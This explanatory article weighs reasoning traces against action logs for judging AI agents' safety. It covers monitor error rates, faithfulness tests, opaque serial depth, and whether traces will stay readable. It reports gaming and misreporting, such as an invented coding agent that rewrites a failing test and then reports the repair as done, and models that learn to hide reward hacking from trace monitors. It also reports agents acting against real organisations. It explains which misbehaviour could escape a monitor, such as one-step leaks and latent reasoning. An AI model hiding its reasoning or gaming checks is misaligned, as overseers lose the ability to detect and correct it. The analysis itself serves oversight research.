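# How much weight a reasoning trace should carry when judging the safety of AI agents

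## Reasoning traces, monitors and the judgements they inform

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers or acts. Researchers call this text the model's chain of thought (CoT), and a reasoning trace is the stored chain of thought from one run. Many AI agents, meaning models that act through tools such as a command line or a web browser, now produce traces. The people who test and supervise agents search these traces for signs of misbehaviour, usually by having a second model read them. Researchers disagree about how much the findings should affect a safety judgement, partly because of how the text is produced and what people use it for.

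### Where the text comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far, including the model's own output. Later steps can therefore use any intermediate result the model has written down. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, turned this into a method. They placed a few worked examples with the steps written out before a problem, and the model imitated the format. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when it had to answer at once, but reached the correct answer, 9, when it wrote out the steps. On a benchmark of harder word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest models they tried. The gain disappeared when the steps came after the answer, which suggests that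 writing the steps first helped the model reach the answer.

This work aimed to improve performance. Wei and colleagues remarked that a chain of thought offers "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added that fully characterising the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

In September 2024 the chain of thought, previously a prompting technique, became a target of training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to use its chain of thought productively through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The model learned to correct its own mistakes and to drop an approach that was failing. It solved 74% of the problems on a 2024 mathematics exam for strong American school students with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. The use of traces for oversight is a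 by-product in the sense that the announcement presented monitoring chiefly as something the company might wish to do later, for instance to look for signs that a model was manipulating a user.

Training does affect what a trace may contain, however. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from several AI developers, universities and the UK government, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that rewarding only the final answer puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good. The reasoning can then include things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. But when an ordinary model is prompted to think aloud, its steps are part of its output and come under the same pressure as the answer to appear helpful and harmless.

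### One run and its records

An agent works in a loop. The model writes reasoning and then issues a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command or open a file. The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model reasons again. The loop ends when the model writes a final report for the user.

In an invented example, a developer at a stationery firm asks a coding agent to repair the function that computes invoice totals. The developer tells it not to change the tests (short programs that check whether code returns the expected values) and says the job is done when all the tests pass. The agent runs the forty tests and thirty-nine pass. The failing test takes 10% off the price of three notebooks at £4.15 each, which comes to £11.205. The test expects £11.21, but the function returns £11.20. The agent changes the rounding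 in the function and runs the tests again, and now two others fail. Its chain of thought then reads: "Changing the rounding breaks two other tests, so the expected value here is probably out of date. I'll put 11.20 in the failing test." It undoes its change to the function and writes the new number into the test file, and all forty tests pass. Its entire final report is "Fixed the invoice rounding; all 40 tests pass."

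Someone who reads only the final report would wrongly believe that the agent had made the repair. Someone who reads the actions (the tool calls and their results) can see the write to the test file, which establishes that the agent broke the rule. But they must know the rule and notice one changed line, which is easy in a run of seven calls and much harder in a run of seven hundred. The actions also don't show why the agent made the edit. Someone who reads the trace sees the plan stated plainly before the edit takes place, and could still prevent it. They also see a reason, which may or may not be the real one. If the agent had made the edit without comment, the trace would have been useless here, while the record of actions would have been just as useful.

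A monitor is a person, model, or program that reviews an agent's reasoning, actions, or both. The program can be as simple as one that flags every write to a test folder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that it is now common to have a language model review an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. An action-only monitor sees the agent's tool calls and outputs but not its reasoning.

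The trace that reaches a monitor may differ from the one the model wrote. A raw trace is complete, but a summary written by another model can omit the only sentence of interest. A summary of the stationery run, for example, might read "Investigated a rounding discrepancy and updated the test suite", which is accurate but would raise no concern. Some developers withhold the raw trace. With o1, OpenAI showed users a model-written summary and kept the original, partly to preserve the option of monitoring it. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, complained that API customers paid for reasoning tokens they could not see. Outside teams often cannot choose which version they get, and a claim that "the traces were clean" means little unless one knows which version the monitor had.

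### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how accurately a trace describes what caused the model's answer or action. In a common test, experimenters add a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer and the chain of thought never mentions it, they count the chain as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this inference is too strong because it assumes that a model's internal computation could be translated cleanly into a step-by-step account. A chain that omits the hint may still be accurate in what it includes.

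The stationery agent can illustrate the more serious case, in which the account is wrong. Suppose the firm repeats the task a hundred times and, in half of the runs, deletes the remark that the job counts as done when all the tests pass. The agent overwrites the expected value in thirty of the fifty runs with the remark and in two of the fifty without it. If the agent overwrote the value because it believed the test was out of date, the two numbers should be close. The remark evidently causes most of the overwriting, yet in all thirty traces the agent writes only that the expected value is probably old. These traces are unfaithful as explanations, but each contains the plan to change the test, which is all a monitor needs to detect tampering.

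*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that the practical question is whether a trace contains enough information for developers to monitor a model. METR's own experiments suggest that it might, although people often take the findings on unfaithfulness to show that traces are useless for monitoring. METR prefers to regard the chain of thought more as a scratchpad, a tool for memory and planning, than as a story the model tells about itself. Developers can learn a lot from a scratchpad, even though they cannot take the reasons in it at face value.

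Monitorability is how well a monitor can determine, from the available evidence, whether an agent did a given thing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it in terms of actions, outputs and other evidence, so a trace is only one source, and a model with no legible trace may still be monitorable to a degree. There is some disagreement about whether monitorability belongs to the model alone. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) treats it as intrinsic to the model under study and independent of the monitor's abilities, but the paper's score comes from applying a particular monitor, and a weak monitor could make a legible trace look opaque. It seems safer to attach any such score to the combination of model, monitor, evidence and kind of misbehaviour.

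Researchers also use indirect indicators. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two. No-CoT capability is how hard a task a model can do without writing any reasoning, and CoT controllability is how well it can follow instructions about what its reasoning text may contain. When a model cannot do a task without writing out its reasoning, a condition called necessity, some of the working has to appear in the trace. As no-CoT capability rises, fewer tasks meet this condition. A model with high controllability could write out its reasoning but leave out the revealing parts. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect proxies, and neither measures how often a monitor judges a run correctly.

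### Counting a monitor's errors

That count needs three figures. The catch rate is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. The base rate is the share of all runs that are bad. To measure the catch rate, a team must know which runs were bad, so it often plants a known kind of misbehaviour in some runs. These runs are called seeded violations.

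Say the stationery firm has a thousand runs and the agent tampered with tests in twenty of them, a base rate of 2%. A monitor flags sixteen of the twenty, a catch rate of 80%, and 49 of the 980 harmless runs, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Both rates look respectable. Of the 65 flags, however, three in four point at harmless runs, because harmless runs are so much more numerous. (The catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a run is bad.)

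Two monitors can have the same overall score but make different errors. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* scores a monitor by multiplying its catch rate by the share of harmless runs it does not flag, which gives the firm's monitor 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor with a catch rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has the same score. On the firm's thousand runs, this second monitor would catch 19 cases of tampering instead of 16, but it would raise 196 false alarms instead of 49. Which monitor is better for the firm depends on what it plans to do with the flags.

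### Four judgements

AISI divides the oversight of AI systems into auditing before deployment, monitoring during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Auditors use a reasoning trace for two different judgements, scoring an evaluation run and explaining a surprising score. People monitoring a system use it to decide whether to stop a live action, and investigators use it to reconstruct an incident.

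Scoring is the most routine of these judgements. An evaluator decides which runs in a batch count as successes, failures or cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a monitor misses the edited test in the stationery run, the agent gets credit for a repair it did not make. A monitor can also flag an honest run and deny the agent credit it earned. Both errors bias the average score. A team that knows its monitor's error rates can correct for some of the bias, and it can score the runs again if it has kept them. The harm becomes serious when someone makes a release decision before the scores are corrected.

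Teams read traces to explain surprising scores, such as when a capable model fails an easy task or a weak one does suspiciously well. Korbak and colleagues list memorised answers, bugs in the test software and evaluation awareness among the common causes. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, which can change how it behaves. An unfaithful trace does more harm here than in scoring, because the team is looking for a cause, and a wrong explanation leads it to fix the wrong thing or dismiss a real failing as a bug. But the explanation is usually easy to check, since the team can fix the supposed bug and run the task again.

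A monitor judging a live action may not get a second attempt. A missed alarm can mean a deleted database or an attack on somebody else's computers, and false alarms interrupt legitimate work, possibly thousands of times a day when harmful actions are rare. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system across OpenAI's research infrastructure that cuts off a job's access to the model at most 35 seconds after an instruction to stop it. The monitor's reading time adds to this delay, and an agent can make several tool calls in half a minute. This makes it attractive to monitor reasoning that comes before an action. How much a false alarm disrupts work also depends on the response to it. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with a high false-alarm rate can be useful where having the model retry the step uses few resources.

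An incident investigation begins after the harm has happened. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later published an inquiry into why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. Investigators have time to read the trace slowly and compare it with every log they have. A false lead therefore wastes only hours, but a false conclusion is much more serious because the remedy depends on it. If investigators wrongly conclude from the trace that the model misunderstood an instruction, they will rewrite the instruction and put the same model back to work.

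## The view that traces deserve heavy weight on hard tasks

Researchers who give reasoning traces heavy weight usually do so only for tasks too hard for a model to complete without writing out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues make the case for this view in a paper with more than forty authors, endorsed by senior figures such as Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. The paper gives two reasons why a trace may reveal misbehaviour. One is necessity, meaning that the model has to write out its reasoning to complete the task, which is true only of these hard tasks. The other is propensity, meaning that the model tends to write out its reasoning even when it could manage without it. Supporters of this view rely mainly on necessity, because a model can lose a habit more easily than it can overcome a limit on its computation.

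### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text through a fixed stack of layers. To produce one token, the model passes numbers up the stack from the first layer to the last. A layer can use results from the layers below it, for the current token or for earlier ones, but not from the layers above. If each step of reasoning needs the result of the step before, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can complete before it produces a token.

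The new token then goes back in at the bottom of the stack, which is the only way a result from the top can reach the bottom. Korbak and colleagues compare the written text to working memory. When a task needs more dependent steps than the stack can hold, some intermediate results have to appear in the text.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* by training transformers on four artificial problems. Three were serial, meaning that each step acts on the result of the one before, so the work is hard to divide up. In one of these, the model received a list of reshufflings of the same few objects and had to work out the final order. The fourth problem was a form of addition, which a network can do in parallel by adding many pairs of numbers at once. The transformers needed a great many layers to solve the serial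 problems without a chain of thought, if they could solve them at all, but only a few layers with one. Li and colleagues also prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve.

The length of the trace also matters. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain of thought adds little power if it grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, or roughly ten steps for a thousand tokens and twenty for a million. A chain that grows in proportion to the input adds real power on sequential problems. The necessity argument therefore gives little reason to trust a trace of only a sentence or two.

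These results establish the argument's architectural premise, that an ordinary transformer can do only a limited amount of serial work before it writes something down. To reach a judgement about safety, the argument needs two more premises, both empirical. One is that the misbehaviour requires more serial work than the model can do without writing. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for many of the most severe risks, such as sabotage or a model copying itself to an outside computer, because these require planning ahead and avoiding detection. But they call it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

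The other empirical premise is that people can understand what the model writes. Korbak and colleagues base this on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text written mostly by humans. A model that has learned to use words as people do will tend to use them that way in its reasoning. They combine the two premises in the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand that reasoning.

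### How secure the architectural premise is

Researchers can check the architectural premise from a model's design, without running the model. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do between points that people can read, such as two tokens. They count elementary operations that take at most two numbers each. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, since a network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums. The depth of Google's Gemma 3 models is at most 4,490 for the smallest one they analysed and 11,662 for the largest. These figures limit only the arithmetic, and nobody knows how to convert them into planning steps, which is one reason researchers also measure no-CoT capability directly.

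A model's depth depends mostly on its number of layers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, define a closely related measure and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the number of values the model holds for each token at each layer, and S is the length of the text in tokens. The formula rounds each logarithm up. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 values per token and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the values per token adds only 240 to the depth, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth had grown slowly in open models in recent years and that no open model that reasons in text exceeded a depth of 17,000. On these figures, making ordinary transformers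 larger would weaken the premise only gradually.

A design change could weaken it much faster. In latent reasoning, a model feeds its internal numbers straight back into the first layer instead of turning them into a token. After a thousand such steps, the 60-layer model would have a depth of about 5.2 million, and a monitor would have no text to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that storing internal numbers in memory between queries is worse still, because the hidden computation behind each stored item can keep growing.

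In September 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, meaning it runs some of its layers more than once for each token. Safety researchers worried that part of its reasoning would no longer appear in words. Sheffield and colleagues cite a reply from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the paper by Korbak and colleagues. He said the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, the repeated layers may matter little in themselves. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that a model that runs 32 layers twice is not inherently harder to monitor than one that runs 64 layers once.

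Astra's traces are nevertheless much less monitorable than those of OpenAI's earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed. Outside evaluators can't check the depth of a closed model, so they have to rely on what the developer discloses to judge whether the architectural premise holds.

### Why models write more than they need to

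The stationery agent didn't need to write "I'll put 11.20 in the failing test" before it overwrote the expected value, because the edit takes only one step. When misbehaviour this simple shows up in a trace, the reason is propensity, the agent's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't have to.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) attributes such candour partly to the lack of direct pressure on the reasoning. Training also favours reasoning that helps produce a rewarded answer, so the text should contain thinking that the model uses. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

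But they also describe monitoring that relies on propensity as "not generally robust". A training penalty on long reasoning might make a model skip the steps a monitor needs, and a model might write differently if it recognised that its trace was being monitored.

Some of the evidence for trace monitoring comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a 2025 study of reward hacking in coding environments by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, much as the stationery agent got forty passing tests without repairing the function. The monitor, a language model less capable than the agent, detected cheating more effectively when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. This is encouraging for oversight because developers may often have to supervise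 their strongest model with a weaker one.

Baker and colleagues then used the monitor in training, reducing the model's reward when its reasoning looked like cheating. Under too much of this pressure, the model learned to keep its intentions out of the trace and continued cheating. A trace with no sign of cheating would be very weak evidence that a model trained this way was behaving well, so an evaluator needs to know whether the developer has penalised the model for the content of its reasoning.

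Indirect pressure may have a similar effect. Korbak and colleagues note that the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good could change the reasoning too. They also worry about developers who use a trace monitor to find and fix flaws in their training environments. Over several training runs, this could favour models whose cheating does not show in the trace.

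The coding results do not show whether the models wrote out their reasoning from necessity or propensity. The tasks may have been hard enough to require written reasoning, but cheating on a test can be very simple. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the monitorability in such examples comes from each. The difference would matter a great deal if a model had an incentive to hide its reasoning, because it could stop writing down everything except the reasoning it had to write down to do the task.

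### How much a clean trace can rule out

A stated plan to cheat is strong evidence however easy the task was. When the monitor finds nothing, the evaluator must decide whether the model could have misbehaved without reasoning about it in the trace. On this view, a clean trace is strong evidence only against misbehaviour that needs extended reasoning.

Suppose the stationery firm gives its agent access to email and to the accounts. If the agent already has the customer list and an outside address, it can send the list with a single tool call. That takes almost no reasoning, so its trace might well not mention the email. Hiding a £40,000 shortfall until after the annual audit would take much more. The agent would have to find out which reports the auditor compares, work out which entries would make them agree, calculate the new amounts, and revise all of this when new invoices arrive. Each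 step depends on the results of earlier ones. If the model can't do this much reasoning without writing, some of it has to appear in the text.

Some invented error rates illustrate the difference between the two cases. Suppose the firm's monitor reads only traces and wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs. It misses 3% of runs with a long concealment plan, but 60% of runs with a one-step leak. When the monitor does not flag a run, the odds that the run is bad are multiplied by the share of bad runs it misses divided by the share of harmless runs it leaves unflagged. This factor is 0.03 / 0.95, or about 0.03, for the concealment plan and 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63, for the leak. If each kind of misbehaviour occurs in 2% of runs, the absence of a flag lowers the probability of a concealment plan from 2% to about 0.06%, but lowers the probability of a leak only to about 1.3%.

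Which case applies depends on how much the model has to work out between one piece of text and the next. The number of actions in a run is a poor guide to this, since an agent might delete five hundred files one after another with no more thought than it needs to delete one.

How much reasoning a harmful action requires also depends on the agent's access. An agent that had to break into a company's payment system to move money out would need elaborate planning, but one that already had permission to make payments could do it with a single instruction. Korbak and colleagues expect the number of dangerous actions that need little reasoning to grow as people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. An evaluator who relied on clean traces when the agent could only read the accounts would have to reconsider after the company let it make payments.

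The architectural argument shows that intermediate results must pass through text when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing, but tool calls are also text. An agent could save half-finished calculations to a file and read them back later without repeating them in its chain of thought. A monitor would then need the record of actions to follow the plan. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to read everything an agent writes than to read its reasoning alone.

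### Whether the reader will understand the text

Even when a model has to write out some reasoning, a reader may not understand it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) identifies two main ways monitoring of a necessary chain of thought could fail. The model might not put its reasoning into words at all, or it might use words that carry a hidden meaning. Sheffield and colleagues' proposed measure would not reveal a hidden meaning. It treats a chain of thought as readable if the model originally learned to produce those tokens from human material, even if later training has garbled the text. They chose this rule so that developers could calculate depth before training a model. A model with low depth can therefore still produce a trace that nobody can follow.

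The more of its language a model learned from people, the more reason there is to expect its reasoning trace to be readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that reasoning training adds a separate incentive to write whatever helps solve the problem. They think this has so far shaped the chain of thought less than pretraining has, but that much more reasoning training could change the balance. In tests they summarise, models that needed a chain of thought to perform well struggled to avoid detection by a monitor while still doing the task. They add that a model with enough capability or suitable training could probably succeed. The tests therefore support giving traces heavy weight on hard tasks for the models tested, but not necessarily for future ones.

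The trace may also be readable but leave out the part that matters. Imagine that the stationery firm asks its agent to choose a paper supplier from forty quotes. The agent needs to write a lot to compare prices, delivery times and discounts, but a preference for one supplier might require no writing and could still settle a close decision. The trace would be necessary for the answer and would contain an honest comparison, but it would not show the improper influence. Korbak and colleagues accept that even on hard tasks the trace may contain only benign-looking reasoning while the incriminating part is hidden. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) report failures of this general kind in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*.

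Korbak and colleagues state that traces represent a model's reasoning incompletely, and still regard them as a valuable extra layer of safety. The *Concrete Roadmap* likewise accepts hidden reasoning on tasks that are not dangerous. But the view holds only if the model has to write out the reasoning that a monitor needs. An evaluator can't infer this from the difficulty of the whole task, because a hard task can leave room for easy misbehaviour. In the supplier example, the misbehaviour is easy even though the comparison is difficult.

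### What its proponents ask of developers

Korbak and colleagues warn that monitoring can create a false sense of safety when a task does not require written reasoning. They also think future models may deliberately obscure their written reasoning. They therefore ask developers to create standard tests of monitorability and publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's capabilities and risks at release.

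Korbak and colleagues want these results to influence decisions about training and deployment. If monitorability falls during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. They say a developer who adopts a design without a readable chain of thought should explain the decision in the system card. However, they think a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising the reasoning made the model much better behaved.

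Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to show traces to users. Users could report problems that developers had missed, but showing them traces might also pressure developers to train the reasoning to look safe. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report opaque serial depth too, because developers can calculate it before committing to a design. Korbak and colleagues want more investment in trace monitoring, but only as an addition to existing safety research, preferably alongside other monitors that fail in different ways.

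## The view that actions and logs should outweigh traces

Sceptics would judge an agent mainly by its actions, using its tool calls and the logs of the computers it worked on, and would treat its reasoning as a source of leads to check. They make three claims that people often treat as one: that traces give an inaccurate account of why a model acted, that traces are redundant once there is a log of the actions, and that relying on traces will become unsafe as models improve. Any of these could be true even if the others were false, and the best-known experiments address only the first.

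### Answers with an unmentioned cause

Turpin and colleagues published an early test of the accuracy of chains of thought in 2023. According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing feature, such as worked examples in which the right answer is always option A. The feature changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention it, so the answers depended on something besides the written reasoning. Because this work predates models trained to reason, it is weak evidence of how accurate today's traces are.

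Anthropic later ran a similar test on a reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions, first without and then with a clue to the answer. One clue was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Another was code, apparently from the program that would grade the answer, which accepted only A. Whenever the clue turned a wrong answer into a right one, the researchers checked whether the model acknowledged using it. According to METR, the model did so in 60% of cases with clues like the professor's remark and in none with the grading code. The result for the grading code is more worrying, because exploiting a grader is much closer to the misbehaviour that monitors look for.

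Guessing may explain some of the cases in which the model seemed to use a clue without mentioning it. METR asked the same model 198 multiple-choice questions twice, with no clue either time. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. In a hint test, researchers would have attributed those 16 corrections to the clue and counted the reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic corrected for random guessing in a 2025 follow-up. METR objects that the correction assumes the model is equally likely to pick any option, whereas a model that has ruled out two wrong options of four will guess right half the time. Guessing can't easily explain why the model acknowledged one kind of clue so much more often than another. But METR also found that the results were sensitive to small changes in how a clue was presented, so neither percentage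 is a stable property of the model.

Results also vary widely between models. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* compares reasoning models with ordinary models trained to follow instructions. With the professor's opinion as the cue, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7% for monitorability, against 43.9% for the ordinary Qwen 2.5 72B. In between 67% and 76% of all cases, a misleading cue left the model's correct answer unchanged. Many models did not mention the cue in these cases either. The study calls this hidden unfaithfulness, but a model that ignored a cue may have had no reason to write about it.

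Sceptics also object to how other researchers use traces. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, such as self-driving vehicles, the count was 17 of 27. If the hint tests are roughly right, a doctor or engineer who accepts the written reasons as the real ones may trust a decision that rests on something else.

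### Contradictions on ordinary questions

The sceptics' case would be weaker if unfaithful reasoning appeared only when experimenters had planted a hint, which is an artificial setup. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, therefore asked models pairs of plain factual questions with the comparison reversed. One pair asked whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo in New York, and whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong once, and its reasoning may show how it reached both answers.

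They used 7,400 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if at least 15 of the 20 answers were the same and the errors followed a bias the model showed across similar questions. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, when allowed a small amount of reasoning, to 19.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The share was 5.3% for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model.

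In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 compared the release dates of two films. It answered yes in 25 of 25 runs to the original question and in 23 of 25 runs to the reversed question, and it gave different dates for one of the films. The model turned out to lack the release date for that film. Anyone reading only one of these traces would have seen a sensible comparison of two dates.

The obvious interpretation is that the model chose its answer first and then found reasons for it. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question might instead change which facts the model recalls, and that those facts might then determine the answer. The trace could then be accurate about the cause even though the facts in it were wrong. However, they also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and found part of the bias already present before the reasoning began,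 which is evidence against this second explanation.

The headline rates also combine different kinds of failure. Arcuschin and colleagues read 45 of the unfaithful pairs from Claude Sonnet 3.7 without extended thinking, which had an overall rate of 16.3%. In 84% of them, the model gave the same reasoning both times and failed to reverse its yes-or-no answer. That looks more like a slip than a rationalisation, and a careful reader could catch it because the stated facts contradict the answer. In most of the unfaithful pairs from the other models they examined, the model changed the facts, which is much harder to spot in a single trace.

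Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. When Arcuschin and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's reasoning allowance from 1,024 tokens to 64,000, the number of unfaithful pairs rose to 551, or about 7.4%. The model had often declined to answer for lack of information under the smaller allowance, but under the larger one it sometimes continued and invented reasons. Models also reached correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition, through clearly illogical steps that they didn't acknowledge. Even if a hard task forces a model to write out some reasoning, that reasoning can be an inaccurate account of how it reached its answer.

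These results are more relevant to explaining a surprising score than to detecting misbehaviour. None of the factual questions involved misbehaviour, and a model that makes up a film's release date might still write down its plan to edit a file.

### Computation that never becomes text

A broader argument for scepticism does not depend on how often traces are unfaithful. A model does a great deal of internal computation to process the prompt before it writes its first word of reasoning. That computation could determine a harmful action, and the reasoning written afterwards could then have no influence on the outcome. The probe results of Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that something like this can happen with simple yes-or-no questions.

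Each token in a reasoning trace also carries only a small part of what the network computed to produce it, so a model might do something objectionable in that computation while its words describe something else. Close analysis of the wording might reveal this, but the signs could be subtle, and there might be none if the model decided before the reasoning began.

Even with the limit on serial depth described in the previous section, a model can make a short decision of this kind, such as whether to favour one supplier, without writing it out. Some people would respond by preventing models from doing any computation they don't write out, and so would ban recurrent designs. Nobody can prevent all such computation, because a model has to do some of it to read the prompt.

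Defenders of traces often reply that current models are poor at hiding their reasoning. Sceptics answer that this may not last. Developers adopted the chain of thought because it made models more capable, and if a less readable kind of reasoning worked better, they would face commercial pressure to use it. It would also be strange to expect models to improve rapidly at nearly everything else while relying on them to stay bad at hiding their reasoning.

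This argument implies that safety researchers should put more effort into reading models' internal states. Some companies already sell tools for this. The business magazine Inc. Russia describes a Goodfire product that runs small classifiers on a model's internal activity, which should be harder to fake than outward behaviour. This recommendation is less well supported than the criticism of traces, because the existing tools may not be good enough and an outside team testing a closed model usually can't see its internals. A team that accepts the whole argument could reasonably keep its trace monitor until it has something better, provided it doesn't treat a lack of alerts as proof of good behaviour.

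### What logs already record

Other sceptics trust ordinary computer records. According to Inc. Russia, Willison prefers detailed logs of network activity and traditional analysis tools to AI monitors, and thinks that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic watched its network closely enough. He worries that a malicious model might suspect another model of monitoring it and try to deceive that model. This objection applies to all AI monitors, including those that read only actions. The same article quotes the head of Tailscale, a networking company, who would supervise agents using the principles that already govern ordinary users' network access.

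This approach works well for the stationery firm's customer list. If the agent emails the list to an outsider, the mail server records the message even if it doesn't appear in the trace, and a simple program can flag every message to an unfamiliar address. No one has to interpret the agent's reasoning, and the record is the same whether the agent was honest, confused or lying. The log must be kept where the agent cannot alter it.

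The case for giving actions and logs more weight is weaker when each action looks ordinary. An agent that hides a £40,000 shortfall might change a dozen entries by plausible amounts. The log would contain every change, but someone would have to work out how they fitted together, and a sentence in the trace might explain the connection. A trace is redundant only if a person or program would reach the same verdict from the actions alone.

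OpenAI's work on reward hacking is evidence against redundancy in this sense, because the monitor that read the reasoning caught cheating that the action-only monitor missed. OpenAI predicts that the gap will grow as agents' actions become more complex, and gives the example of a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code. The comparison used coding tasks, where actions can be hard to interpret, so we can't tell from it how a trace monitor would compare with a network log when the forbidden act is simply a connection to an outside computer.

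Traces may be more useful for explaining an incident than for detecting it. METR (2026) quotes reasoning from agents as they joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Network logs would not contain that reasoning. The chief executive of Embroidery, which makes monitoring systems, goes much further in Inc. Russia's article, calling written reasoning the most reliable indicator of trouble and comparing it to malware that announces itself.

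Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, doubts that this helps much in practice. He argues that finding misbehaviour in one trace after the event is different from raising a useful alarm across millions of them. Monitoring logs has the same problem unless the rule for flagging them is very simple. A rule that flags any connection out of a sealed test environment might produce few false alarms, whereas a model used to detect suspicious bookkeeping could produce thousands.

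### Whether reliance will become unsafe

The prediction that reliance on traces will become unsafe is about future models, so a good error rate today can't refute it. Evidence about trends is more relevant, and it is mixed. OpenAI found that larger models had more control over what their reasoning text contained, but that control fell when models reasoned for longer or had more training after pretraining. It concluded that controllability is unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at present, which a sceptic can accept while still expecting reliance on traces to become unsafe.

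Commercial decisions could also make traces less useful, even if no model tries to deceive anyone. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitorability tends to rise with the length of the chain of thought, so a developer that shortened the reasoning to save money might lose some monitorability.

Developers can also unintentionally break a condition that trace monitoring depends on. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let the content of some models' reasoning affect their rewards in training, which can teach a model to keep its intentions out of the text. The models were probably not much affected. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the effect on monitorability was unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found the evidence fairly persuasive, and its author estimated that this evidence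 removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had.

The strongest evidence for the prediction is the fall in monitorability from OpenAI's earlier models to GPT-6 Astra, described in the previous section. One such fall does not establish a trend, but it means that an evaluator who trusted the earlier models' traces was not justified in trusting Astra's as much.

### METR's experiment with harder clues

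The main reply to the hint tests is that their hints were too easy. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear in its reasoning. The necessity argument covers only behaviour that takes more thought than that. In an August 2025 piece, METR gives the fullest version of this reply and tests it by making the hints harder to understand.

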